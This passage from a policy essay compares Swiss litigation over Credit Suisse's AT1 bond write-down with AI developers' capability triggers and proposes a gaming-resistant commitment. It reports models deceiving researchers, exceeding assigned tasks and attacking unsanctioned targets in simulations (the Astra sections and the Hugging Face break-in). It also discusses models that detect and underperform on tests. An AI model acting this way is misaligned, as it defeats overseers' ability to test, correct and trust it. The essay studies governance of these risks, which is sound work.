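The bonds had an accounting trigger, which Swiss rules required to be no lower than a CET1 ratio of 7%. Credit Suisse had reported a ratio of 14.1% for the end of 2022, and nobody claimed that it had since fallen to the trigger. The bonds also had a non-viability trigger, which the contract called a "viability event". This could happen in two ways:

- FINMA tells the bank that a write-down is essential to keep it from failing, because the usual ways of improving its capital are inadequate or impractical.
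- The usual ways are inadequate or impractical, and the bank receives a firm promise of extraordinary public support that improves its capital adequacy. FINMA must also judge that the bank would have failed without the support.

In its order, FINMA relied only on the public support. It argued that the bank had received extraordinary loans, that these improved its capital as well as its liquidity, and that it would have failed without them. During the litigation, FINMA added that a write-down had also been essential to prevent failure. It is hard to see how, since a write-down brings in no cash and Credit Suisse needed cash.

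A loan does not directly add to a bank's equity, because the bank must repay it. FINMA and UBS therefore argued that the loans had protected capital indirectly, because without them Credit Suisse's subsidiaries would have had to stop business and value their assets at quick-sale prices. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 90 has equity of 10, but if it could sell the assets for only 85, it would be insolvent. On this view, a loan that prevents the sale preserves the equity of 10.

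The argument makes economic sense, because solvency and liquidity are hard to separate during a run. But under it, almost any emergency loan would count as capital support, which a bondholder reading the contract would not have expected.

### The judgment of October 2025

The court ruled against FINMA on 1 October 2025. It found that the public support had to be a response to inadequate capital, and Credit Suisse had read the contract the same way in its email. The government had told parliament ten days after the takeover that the bank had always met its capital requirements.

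The judges also rejected the argument about quick sales. FINMA had told them that the authorities considered several options that weekend, including nationalising the bank, and had orders for a restructuring and a bankruptcy ready to sign. The judges concluded that collapse had not been the only alternative to the loans. The government had also promised to cover losses of up to CHF 9 billion, but it made that promise to UBS, and the contract required support for Credit Suisse.

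FINMA's strongest point was that Swiss rules called for a broader trigger. The Capital Adequacy Ordinance required AT1 terms to provide for a write-down before a bank took public support, or when FINMA ordered one to avoid insolvency. It did not limit public support to support for the bank's capital. But the ordinance governed what the bank had to put in the contract and what FINMA could approve. FINMA had approved narrower terms and investors had bought the bonds on those terms, so FINMA could not apply the broader trigger during a crisis.

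Without the contract, FINMA needed another legal basis for the write-off. According to the Federal Administrative Court's summary of its judgment, *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), such a serious interference with property required a clear statutory basis. The court considered the Banking Act's provision on protective measures too vague and found that Article 5a violated the constitution's rules on emergency ordinances, expropriation and property.

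finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* explains the court's view of emergency powers. They exist for situations that the legislature did not foresee, but Switzerland had passed detailed laws on failing large banks after 2008. The judges regarded a run as part of the ordinary risk of banking. Regulators need discretion because a capital ratio can miss a run, but that did not excuse the authorities from writing a clear power to deal with one beforehand.

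The court revoked FINMA's order but did not decide whether to restore the bonds. Revocation alone would not restore them, because Credit Suisse had already carried out the order. This was one of about 360 cases brought by some 3,000 complainants, and the court suspended the others until this decision became final.

### The appeals

FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal, and described the write-down as part of a package that had required extraordinary state support. UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse's place in the proceedings, also appealed to defend the write-down order that Credit Suisse had tried to prevent. If the order stands, UBS keeps a gain of about CHF 16.5 billion.

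Lindemann Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that the appeals went to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the lower court's decision. The bonds therefore remain worthless for now. The appeals were still pending in late October 2026.

Bondholders also sued Switzerland in New York and lost. Swissinfo's *US court dismisses Credit Suisse lawsuit against Switzerland* reports that the first court dismissed the case because of sovereign immunity, which generally protects a state from lawsuits in another country's courts. *CS-Übernahme* (Frank, 2026) reported in July that an appeals court had upheld the dismissal. Neither ruling settles whether the write-down was lawful in Switzerland.

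Decisions by the Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) in two related cases may be more relevant. In one, a shareholder who had invested CHF 149,900 demanded CHF 140,783 from the government. He argued that the government's use of emergency law was unlawful and that it should have acted in autumn 2022. The court dismissed his claim (Bundesgericht, *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen*, 2025), and its written reasons followed in September 2026. According to Baches (2026), in *Das Gericht lässt im Falle eines CS-Aktionärs die Türen offen*, the judges accepted that the conditions for emergency law had been met, though she thinks they left some questions open.

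The other case concerned bonuses. In *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court announced that the government had unlawfully cut the variable pay of Credit Suisse's top three levels of management. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports that the Federal Supreme Court overturned that decision in October 2026. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court found the lower court had read the law too narrowly and ignored what the legislature intended.

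The bonus ruling is encouraging for FINMA because the same lower court decided the bond case and read the authorities' powers narrowly there too. But the Federal Department of Finance's *Variable remuneration at Credit Suisse* (2025) bases the bonus cuts on the Banking Act, which has specific rules on pay at banks that receive state aid. The lower court found no comparably specific rule for cancelling bonds.

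FINMA needs only one sound legal basis, which could be the contract, a statute or the emergency ordinance. The 2026 rulings probably improve its chances, particularly on the ordinance, but they do not settle whether an emergency ordinance can take away bondholders' property or what the contract meant.

### Who decides about an AI model

FINMA does not own shares in the banks it supervises, whereas the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide whether their own companies' models have crossed a threshold. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's framework as an internal policy.

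In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used this discretion differently. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical abilities in GPT-6 Astra and had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later also paused some work on its models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

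Each company may have been right about its own models, but without a common standard or regulator, outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards or was just less cautious. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to look responsible and to keep releasing models.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its title. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

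These reasons concern how the model tended to behave, whereas OpenAI's capability thresholds concern what a model can do. A rule based only on those thresholds could have let GPT-6.1 Astra through. Discretion was useful here, as it is in banking, because the measured quantity did not capture the danger.

The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was probably expensive. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expects sceptics to call it a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety.

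Outsiders could verify that OpenAI had not released the model, but they could not see the test results or know how bad a result had to be to count as a failure, or whether the model was otherwise ready for release. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions while working on the problems. Jackson observes that people had to take its word for this.

Evidence published the same day made the standard harder to infer. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model had also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Still, OpenAI had released one model with worrying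 behaviour and withheld the next, and outsiders could not tell how much worse the next one was.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but he thinks no private company should be making it. A competitor might release a similar model, and OpenAI might decide differently next time. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

### What the law lets authorities do

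Few authorities have that power. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| Law | What a large developer must provide | Power over a model's release |
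|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published framework, incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | No approval needed |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | No approval needed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar disclosures, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | No approval needed |
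| EU, AI Act | Risk assessments, incident reports, and information or access to the model on request | No approval needed, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation in New York at $1 million. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework. These are small sums for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold for the New York law. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

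A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If its framework requires a halt at a stated test score, a prosecutor can check whether the company halted at that score, but a framework that requires only "appropriate" measures leaves the prosecutor to prove that the measures were inappropriate. The Swiss judges could hold FINMA to a clause about capital adequacy because the wording was specific enough to interpret.

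The Illinois audits could help verify facts that outsiders cannot now check, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first US state law to require such audits. But an annual audit may come long after a model's release. California's rules might not have revealed much about GPT-6.1 Astra either, because they require a public report when a developer deploys a new model, and OpenAI did not deploy this one.

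European law comes closest to a regulator's non-viability trigger. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a developer that ignores the request can be fined. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they may be of little use against a model that a company runs only on its own computers in California.

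Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A halt would then be technically possible, but someone would still have to decide when to order it.

An American state that urgently wanted to stop a release might have to rely on a more general law or on emergency powers. FINMA's experience suggests that this can work in the short term, since Credit Suisse obeyed within a day and the bonds are still worthless. But more than three years later, nobody knows whether the order was lawful. An AI developer might challenge an order immediately, and a court could suspend it while considering an unfamiliar technical question.

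### The power to trigger and the power to waive

People misuse the power to require a safeguard differently from the power to let a company go ahead without it. A developer that stops a model unnecessarily mostly harms itself and makes its customers wait, while one that wrongly waives a safeguard endangers people who had no part in the decision.

Jackson's objection is therefore more convincing against a developer's power to waive. Outsiders have little reason to stop OpenAI from withholding a model, though they might want to know whether its staff still use the model. An unreleased model played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in.

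A regulator that triggers a CoCo without need takes money from bondholders, so courts have good reason to examine its authority. They would also have good reason to examine the authority of a government that ordered a developer to withdraw a model, but a developer that stops voluntarily needs no such authority.

OpenAI itself decided both that GPT-6 Astra was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days after declaring it Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI had been tightening its procedures since at least early August, so the two-day gap does not mean the declaration was empty.

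Adding a second decision-maker helps only if the rules for combining their decisions are right. Suppose two reviewers each fail to recognise a dangerous model 30% of the time, and each wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can stop the model | 9% | 19% |
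| Both must agree to stop it | 51% | 1% |

If two reviewers must agree to stop a model, more dangerous models get through than with one reviewer. If either can stop it, fewer get through, but there are more needless delays. That reduction in dangerous models would be smaller in practice, because reviewers who rely on the same tests will often make the same mistakes.

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can raise an alarm, but the company's leaders can overrule the group, so no member has the veto assumed in the first row of the table.

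The American state laws leave the power to waive a requirement mostly with the developer. In California, a company can change a requirement in its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European rules divide power somewhat more. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but only the Commission can act on the alert. If the Commission requires the developer to withdraw the model, the developer can challenge the decision in court but cannot waive the requirement by editing its framework.

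## How could a capability trigger be made hard to game?

A trigger is hard to game if the people who would gain from moving it can't, or would lose by trying. *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger* (McDonald 2011) gives an example from a proposed CoCo with a market trigger. A trader owns a $1,000 bond that converts into 20 shares when the share price falls below $50, and the price is $51. If the trader can briefly push the price down to $49, the bond converts, and the 20 shares are worth $1,020 once the price recovers to $51. If the bond converts into only 19 shares, they will be worth $969, so the trader has no reason to force the conversion.

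AI developers who gamed a capability trigger would gain mainly by avoiding delay and expense. Several defences could make gaming harder or less rewarding. Nobody seems to have tried them all together, so the case for combining them is inferred from the records of contingent convertible bonds and AI capability commitments.

### Outside testers

The most direct defence against a developer that chooses weak tests is to have someone else do the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. It defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which it considers the highest level in current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. It calls for the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors have more access and assess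 the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but audits at the top two levels are not yet feasible.

If an auditor has only ordinary access to a model, the model will often refuse the auditor's requests, which reveals little about what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Auditors therefore need versions without safeguards, and sometimes the ability to train the model further. They also need the company's records, even when the trigger is a simple formula. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for automated AI research: progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. At five times the trend, a company makes 15 months' progress in three and ends up a year ahead, the same lead it would gain from a full year at double the trend. The paper measures progress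 with an index of benchmark scores, and by its figures Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, reached about 2.7 times the trend.

As they note, a company could avoid this threshold by delaying a release. A model that was exactly five times ahead of trend after three months would appear only 3.75 times ahead if the company waited another month. An auditor who knew when training had finished could correct for the delay.

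Deep access is risky for the developer because auditors could leak trade secrets or expose a model's weights to thieves. Experts are also scarce, and many own shares in the companies they would audit.

A developer could also game the trigger by picking a friendly auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, the auditor may hope to be hired again. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to having the audited company pay. For example, an outside body could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

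Audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues propose that the findings expire when the model or its safeguards change materially. An annual audit, like those Illinois will require from 2028, is better suited to things that change slowly, such as governance.

Anthropic has adopted some of these ideas. Its outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They review the company's Risk Report but do not have to test the model. A full review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its automated-research threshold and if the public report omits important information. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. The Trust can also request a full review at any time.

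### Tests the developer has not seen

A developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to do badly on them, or remove only the knowledge they cover. Keeping the questions private prevents this, as long as the developer cannot read them in its own logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments in which the company cannot watch the tests and the auditor cannot copy the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

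Tests also become less useful as models improve. By spring 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, leading models scored about 52% on a test of practical virology, while experts scored about 22%. One set of written questions about biological threats had become too easy to be useful as a main indicator.

Replacing a test can move the threshold by accident. If models that scored 60 on the old test score 45 on a harder new one, a trigger of 60 has to become 45. The tester can find the equivalent score by giving both tests to several older models. A fixed baseline year, like OpenAI's 2021, also keeps the comparison from shifting, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that it may be too inflexible in the long run.

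Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a test is good, so testers should publish questions as they retire them. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a model from deliberately underperforming whenever it detects that it is being tested.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic has tested how much its models improve people's scores for writing a laboratory protocol, with a doubling as the warning level. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial and underperformed.

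A small trial measured Opus 4.5 at 1.97, just below 2.0, so safeguards that apply only at a measured 2.0 would not apply to it. They would apply if the rule required them unless the developer could rule out a doubling, as in the precautionary activations of 2025, because a small trial with that result cannot rule one out. Under that rule, developers would no longer benefit from weak testing.

Such a default will sometimes restrict harmless models and hinder legitimate biologists. The doubt can also last a long time. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after activating its safeguards, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Filters are tolerable under these conditions, but an indefinite halt would not be. The tester should decide what counts as proof, because otherwise the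 developer could escape the default by accepting its own weak evidence.

### Dual triggers

A commitment can depend on more than one indicator, as conversion does in two proposals for CoCos. In McDonald's version, a bank's bonds convert only if both its share price and an index of financial companies' shares have fallen far enough. Suppose both start at 100, and the triggers are 50 for the bank and 90 for the index. If the bank's shares drop to 40 while the index stands at 110, the bonds remain debt and the bank may go bankrupt. McDonald intended this, so that the bonds would support banks in a general crisis but let a bad bank fail in good times.

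The Squam Lake Working Group's *An Expedited Resolution Mechanism for Distressed Financial Firms* (2009), by fifteen academics, proposes a different pair of conditions for conversion. Regulators must have declared a systemic crisis, and the bank must have broken a term of the bond contract, such as a minimum capital ratio. The group wanted the first condition because debt disciplines managers less if it turns into shares after any large loss. It wanted the second because a declaration alone would convert sound banks' bonds too, which would give banks less reason to stay sound and put regulators under enormous political pressure.

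Requiring two conditions prevents needless conversions but misses more of the necessary ones. Banco Popular failed without a wider banking crisis, so its bonds would probably not have converted under either proposal. McDonald also suspects that regulators would delay declaring a crisis for fear of making it worse. He considers a missed conversion much more serious than a needless one, which the bank can reverse by buying back the shares.

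Capability tests involve the same trade-off. Suppose two independent tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If a flag from either test is enough, the rule misses only 4% of dangerous models (20% × 20%), but it flags 19% of safe ones because only 81% pass both tests (90% × 90%). If both tests must flag a model, the rule flags just 1% of safe models (10% × 10%), but it misses 36% of dangerous ones because it catches only the 64% that both tests flag (80% × 80%).

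In practice the tests' errors are likely to be correlated. Imagine that 10% of dangerous models recognise every test and hold back, and that each test misses a ninth of the rest by chance. Each test still misses 20% overall, but the second now adds much less:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, independent errors | Dangerous models missed, shared blind spot | Safe models flagged, independent errors |
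|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Act on either test | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| Require both tests | 36% | 29% | 1% |

Ten more tests of the same kind would not bring the 11% below 10%. A second method that fails for different reasons, such as having experts use the model on a real task, would help more than another such test.

Whether it is better to act on either test or to require both depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous and the errors are independent, acting on either test catches about 3 more dangerous models than requiring both, but raises about 16 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet when a false alarm means a few months of unnecessary filters, but harder when it stops a year of training.

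A trigger that fires when either test is met is also harder to game than one that requires both, because a developer has to spoil two tests instead of one. Kyle (2017), in *Contingent Capital After the Flood*, makes a similar argument for CoCos. A market trigger can force conversion when regulators are too lenient, and a regulator can act when investors pretend that a bank is healthier than it is. The accounting and regulatory triggers in existing CoCos already work this way.

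The Frontier Model Forum also recommends using several evaluations, because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. It reasonably says that the right combination of evidence is still unclear. But a developer that chooses the combination after seeing the results can pick one that supports the conclusion it wants.

### A slope instead of a cliff

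In Prescott's example, a bank has one share and a debt of 1. Converting the debt into a fixed number of shares could leave two possible share prices or none. Prescott also describes a *sliding conversion*, in which the number of new shares depends on how far the price has fallen. If the share price *p* is between 0.25 and 1.5, the debt converts into (4.75 − 1.5*p*) ÷ 2.5*p* shares.

| Value of the bank | New shares | Share price | Share price with ordinary debt |
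|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Each value of the bank is consistent with only one share price. Conversion transfers nothing at the trigger, so the price does not jump there. Below the trigger, each loss of 0.1 in the bank's value costs shareholders 0.25 instead of 0.1. Conversion can therefore penalize shareholders, which conversion into a fixed two-thirds of a share could not. For very weak banks, Prescott uses a gentler formula that leaves shareholders a little, because if conversion could wipe them out, a share price of zero would be self-fulfilling whatever the bank was worth. His formula works for a bank whose value traders know exactly, and finding one for a real bank would be much harder.

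A test score does not have this pricing problem, but phasing in requirements gradually can still make cheating less worthwhile. Suppose a developer must halt, at a cost of 100, if its model scores 80. If the model would score 81, the developer saves 100 by lowering the score two points. If the requirements instead build up gradually from a score of 60, at a cost of 5 per point, lowering the score two points saves only 10. With the earlier example's 10% chance of exposure and penalty of 200, cheating costs 30 on average in the first case and 21 in the second, so it saves more than it costs only in the first.

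The developer could still profit on the slope by taking ten points off the score, which would save 50 and cost 25 on average. But a ten-point error is easier to detect than a two-point one. Safeguards also can't be added continuously, so a practical version would have several small steps instead of a slope. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several developers already have tiers that call for action well before a risk becomes intolerable.

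### Loosening the rule

None of this helps if the developer can rewrite the commitment when it becomes inconvenient. *Valuation of contingent convertible catastrophe bonds* (2018), which proposes a convertible bond that natural disasters would trigger, says that investors should know the trigger from the date of issue and that there should be "categorically no scope" to alter it later.

AI commitments cannot be that rigid, because the tests and threats change too quickly, but they are currently much looser. California gives companies 30 days to publish a change, so it may take effect before it is published (Mayer Brown, 2025). Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes them no later than the day they take effect. Neither rule gives outsiders time to object before a change takes effect.

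A stronger rule would require notice of perhaps 90 days and an outside body's consent before a developer could weaken a commitment, but would let the developer tighten it immediately. Since the pressure to loosen a threshold is greatest when a particular model is close to it, a weaker commitment should not apply to models already in training. The drawback is that a mistaken requirement would last longer, and the outside body may refuse to let the developer correct it. A developer could also weaken a commitment without changing the wording, by interpreting it more generously, so the tester's interpretation should be final.

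The developer and the tester should each be able to impose safeguards immediately, but the developer should not be able to waive them alone. This would allow a quick response to an unforeseen danger while preventing a chief executive from exempting a model unilaterally. An overcautious tester could still block a safe model, so any hold the tester imposes should lapse after a month or two unless the tester publishes reasons to renew it. The rule against unilateral waivers fails if the developer appoints the people who must consent to them.

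### A draft commitment

The draft below combines these defences for cybersecurity, where testers can watch a model attempt a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues rely on tests in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The draft suits a developer whose models are still below the dangerous level. OpenAI has already declared GPT-6 Astra Critical, so it would have to start with the safeguards in place.

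| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Measure | The percentage of attack steps that the model completes on private simulated networks, and whether experts using it can build a working attack on any of ten well-defended programs. Testers use a version without safeguards. |
| Tester | An accredited organisation that an outside body assigns and pays from a levy on developers. It may train the model further and inspect records of computing use. |
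| Schedule | Monthly for the developer's most capable model, even during training, and before any release or major upgrade. Results expire after six weeks. |
| Threshold | Step 1: a score of 48. Step 2: a score of 72, or a working attack by the experts. Step 3: a score of 80 before the tester has confirmed the safeguards. |
| Consequence | Step 1: build filters, vetted access and protection for the weights. Step 2: no use outside the company, and only monitored use inside it, until the tester confirms them. Step 3: no training of more capable models until then. |
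| Deadline | Step 1: a funded plan within two weeks and finished safeguards within eight months. Steps 2 and 3: immediately. An expired result or refused access moves the model up one step. |
| Override | The developer or the tester can impose the next step for 60 days at a time, with published reasons. A waiver needs both the developer and the outside body, and lasts at most 30 days. |
| Revision | Tightening takes effect at once. Loosening needs 90 days' public notice and the outside body's consent, and never applies to a model already in training. |

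The scores use the earlier assumptions about lead time: danger begins at 80, scores rise by 3 points a month, safeguards take eight months, and test results are typically off by 5 points. If a result is above about 72, the tester can't be 95% sure that the true score is below 80. Eight months earlier, the score would have been 48.

### Trying to break it

A developer that expects a bad result gains little by postponing the test, because the old result soon expires and the model moves up a step. Rapid progress is harder to deal with. If scores rise by 10 points a month, a model goes from 48 to 80 in just over three months, while the safeguards take eight months to put in place. The commitment would then stop training for nearly five months. This would keep the model from customers, but the developer would press hard for a waiver, and the model's weights would still lack full protection against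 theft.

**Weak elicitation.** The tester does the elicitation, so the developer cannot lower the score by making a poor effort. The tester may still miss a technique that users discover later. A model that holds back 20 points on every run would score 60 instead of 80, enough to trigger only step 1. The experts might notice that it could do more, and further training might bring out the hidden ability. If neither worked, the commitment would fail.

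A developer with a model that scores 75 might try to raise the threshold from 72 to 85. The revision rule would stop the new threshold from applying to that model. The developer might instead persuade the outside body to accept a harder test with the same threshold, so testers should run older models on both versions to see whether the new one is harder. If the commitment were only the developer's own promise, the developer could also abandon it. Preventing that would take a law, or a contract with someone who could sue.

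If a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the developer's score does not change, so only a waiver from the outside body can release it from its commitment. If that body refuses, the developer loses customers while the competitor's model poses the danger anyway. One company's commitment cannot solve this, so Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that any developer could exceed. For misuse, they would base the minimum on expected harm, calculated as the number of attacks times the chance of success times the damage from each success.

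Suppose a model raises the number of attacks from 1,000 to 1,500 a year and the success rate from 2% to 3%, and each success does $1 million of damage. Expected harm rises from $20 million to $45 million a year. Releasing the model only to vetted customers would add less expected harm than public access, and publishing its weights could add more. A regulator could then hold two companies to the same figure even if their frameworks used different words. But Anterola and colleagues had to set many of the inputs by their own judgement, and a developer that chose its own inputs could get almost any figure.

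A model could be dangerous in a way that no test covers. For example, a tendency to deceive researchers, which press reports described in GPT-6.1 Astra, could appear at any hacking score. The developer or the tester could impose a step on suspicion, but someone would first have to suspect something. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The tester could spend part of each month on an open-ended search for such risks, which would make finding them more likely, but not certain.

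### The case for judgement

Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments but now thinks that rigid ones often do harm. He led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026. He writes that under the old policy, crossing certain capability thresholds would have required security against the best-funded governments, which Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models had not crossed those thresholds, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

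He also worries that people who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Anthropic's old security standard led the company to concentrate on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its network, and he suspects that it neglected routine improvements as a result. He doubts that a company that stopped alone, without compelling evidence of danger, would persuade others to stop, because they would probably think it was raising a false alarm.

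The alternative is for someone to judge each case on all the evidence, often through a safety case. This has a clear advantage in biology, where a threshold of 72 would be false precision. Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test that still distinguished between models, was accepted across companies, and covered the whole path from planning an attack to carrying it out. They found none, and concluded that nobody could yet set a usable numerical minimum.

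Much of Karnofsky's criticism applies to the consequences of the old rules more than to fixing rules in advance. Staff were under pressure because an honest answer could have led to a long pause. Smaller steps would reduce that pressure, and so would having someone outside the company make the finding. He also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, because a public target made many busy teams cooperate. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, which the first two steps of the draft could be.

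Triggers that rely on judgement can also be gamed, because the people who write a safety case usually want to release the model. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which arguments were adequate. Without third parties, the policy depends on trust in Anthropic, as Mowshowitz suggests by subtitling his post on the rewritten policy "A Matter of Trust".

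According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before safeguards are applied, and a safety case or an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. A fixed rule can also set when a developer must make that case, with an independent reviewer judging whether it is good enough. Where no reliable score exists, as in biology, the rule can use a date or an event instead, such as requiring a review before every release.

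Step 3 of the draft is the hardest to defend. Karnofsky does not believe that a policy like this will make any leading company stop alone for long. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 do not refute him, since the known delays lasted only weeks. If he is right, a company would drop step 3 the first time it became expensive, and might discredit the other two steps by doing so. It would do better to promise the first two on its own and support a law that imposed the third on every company.
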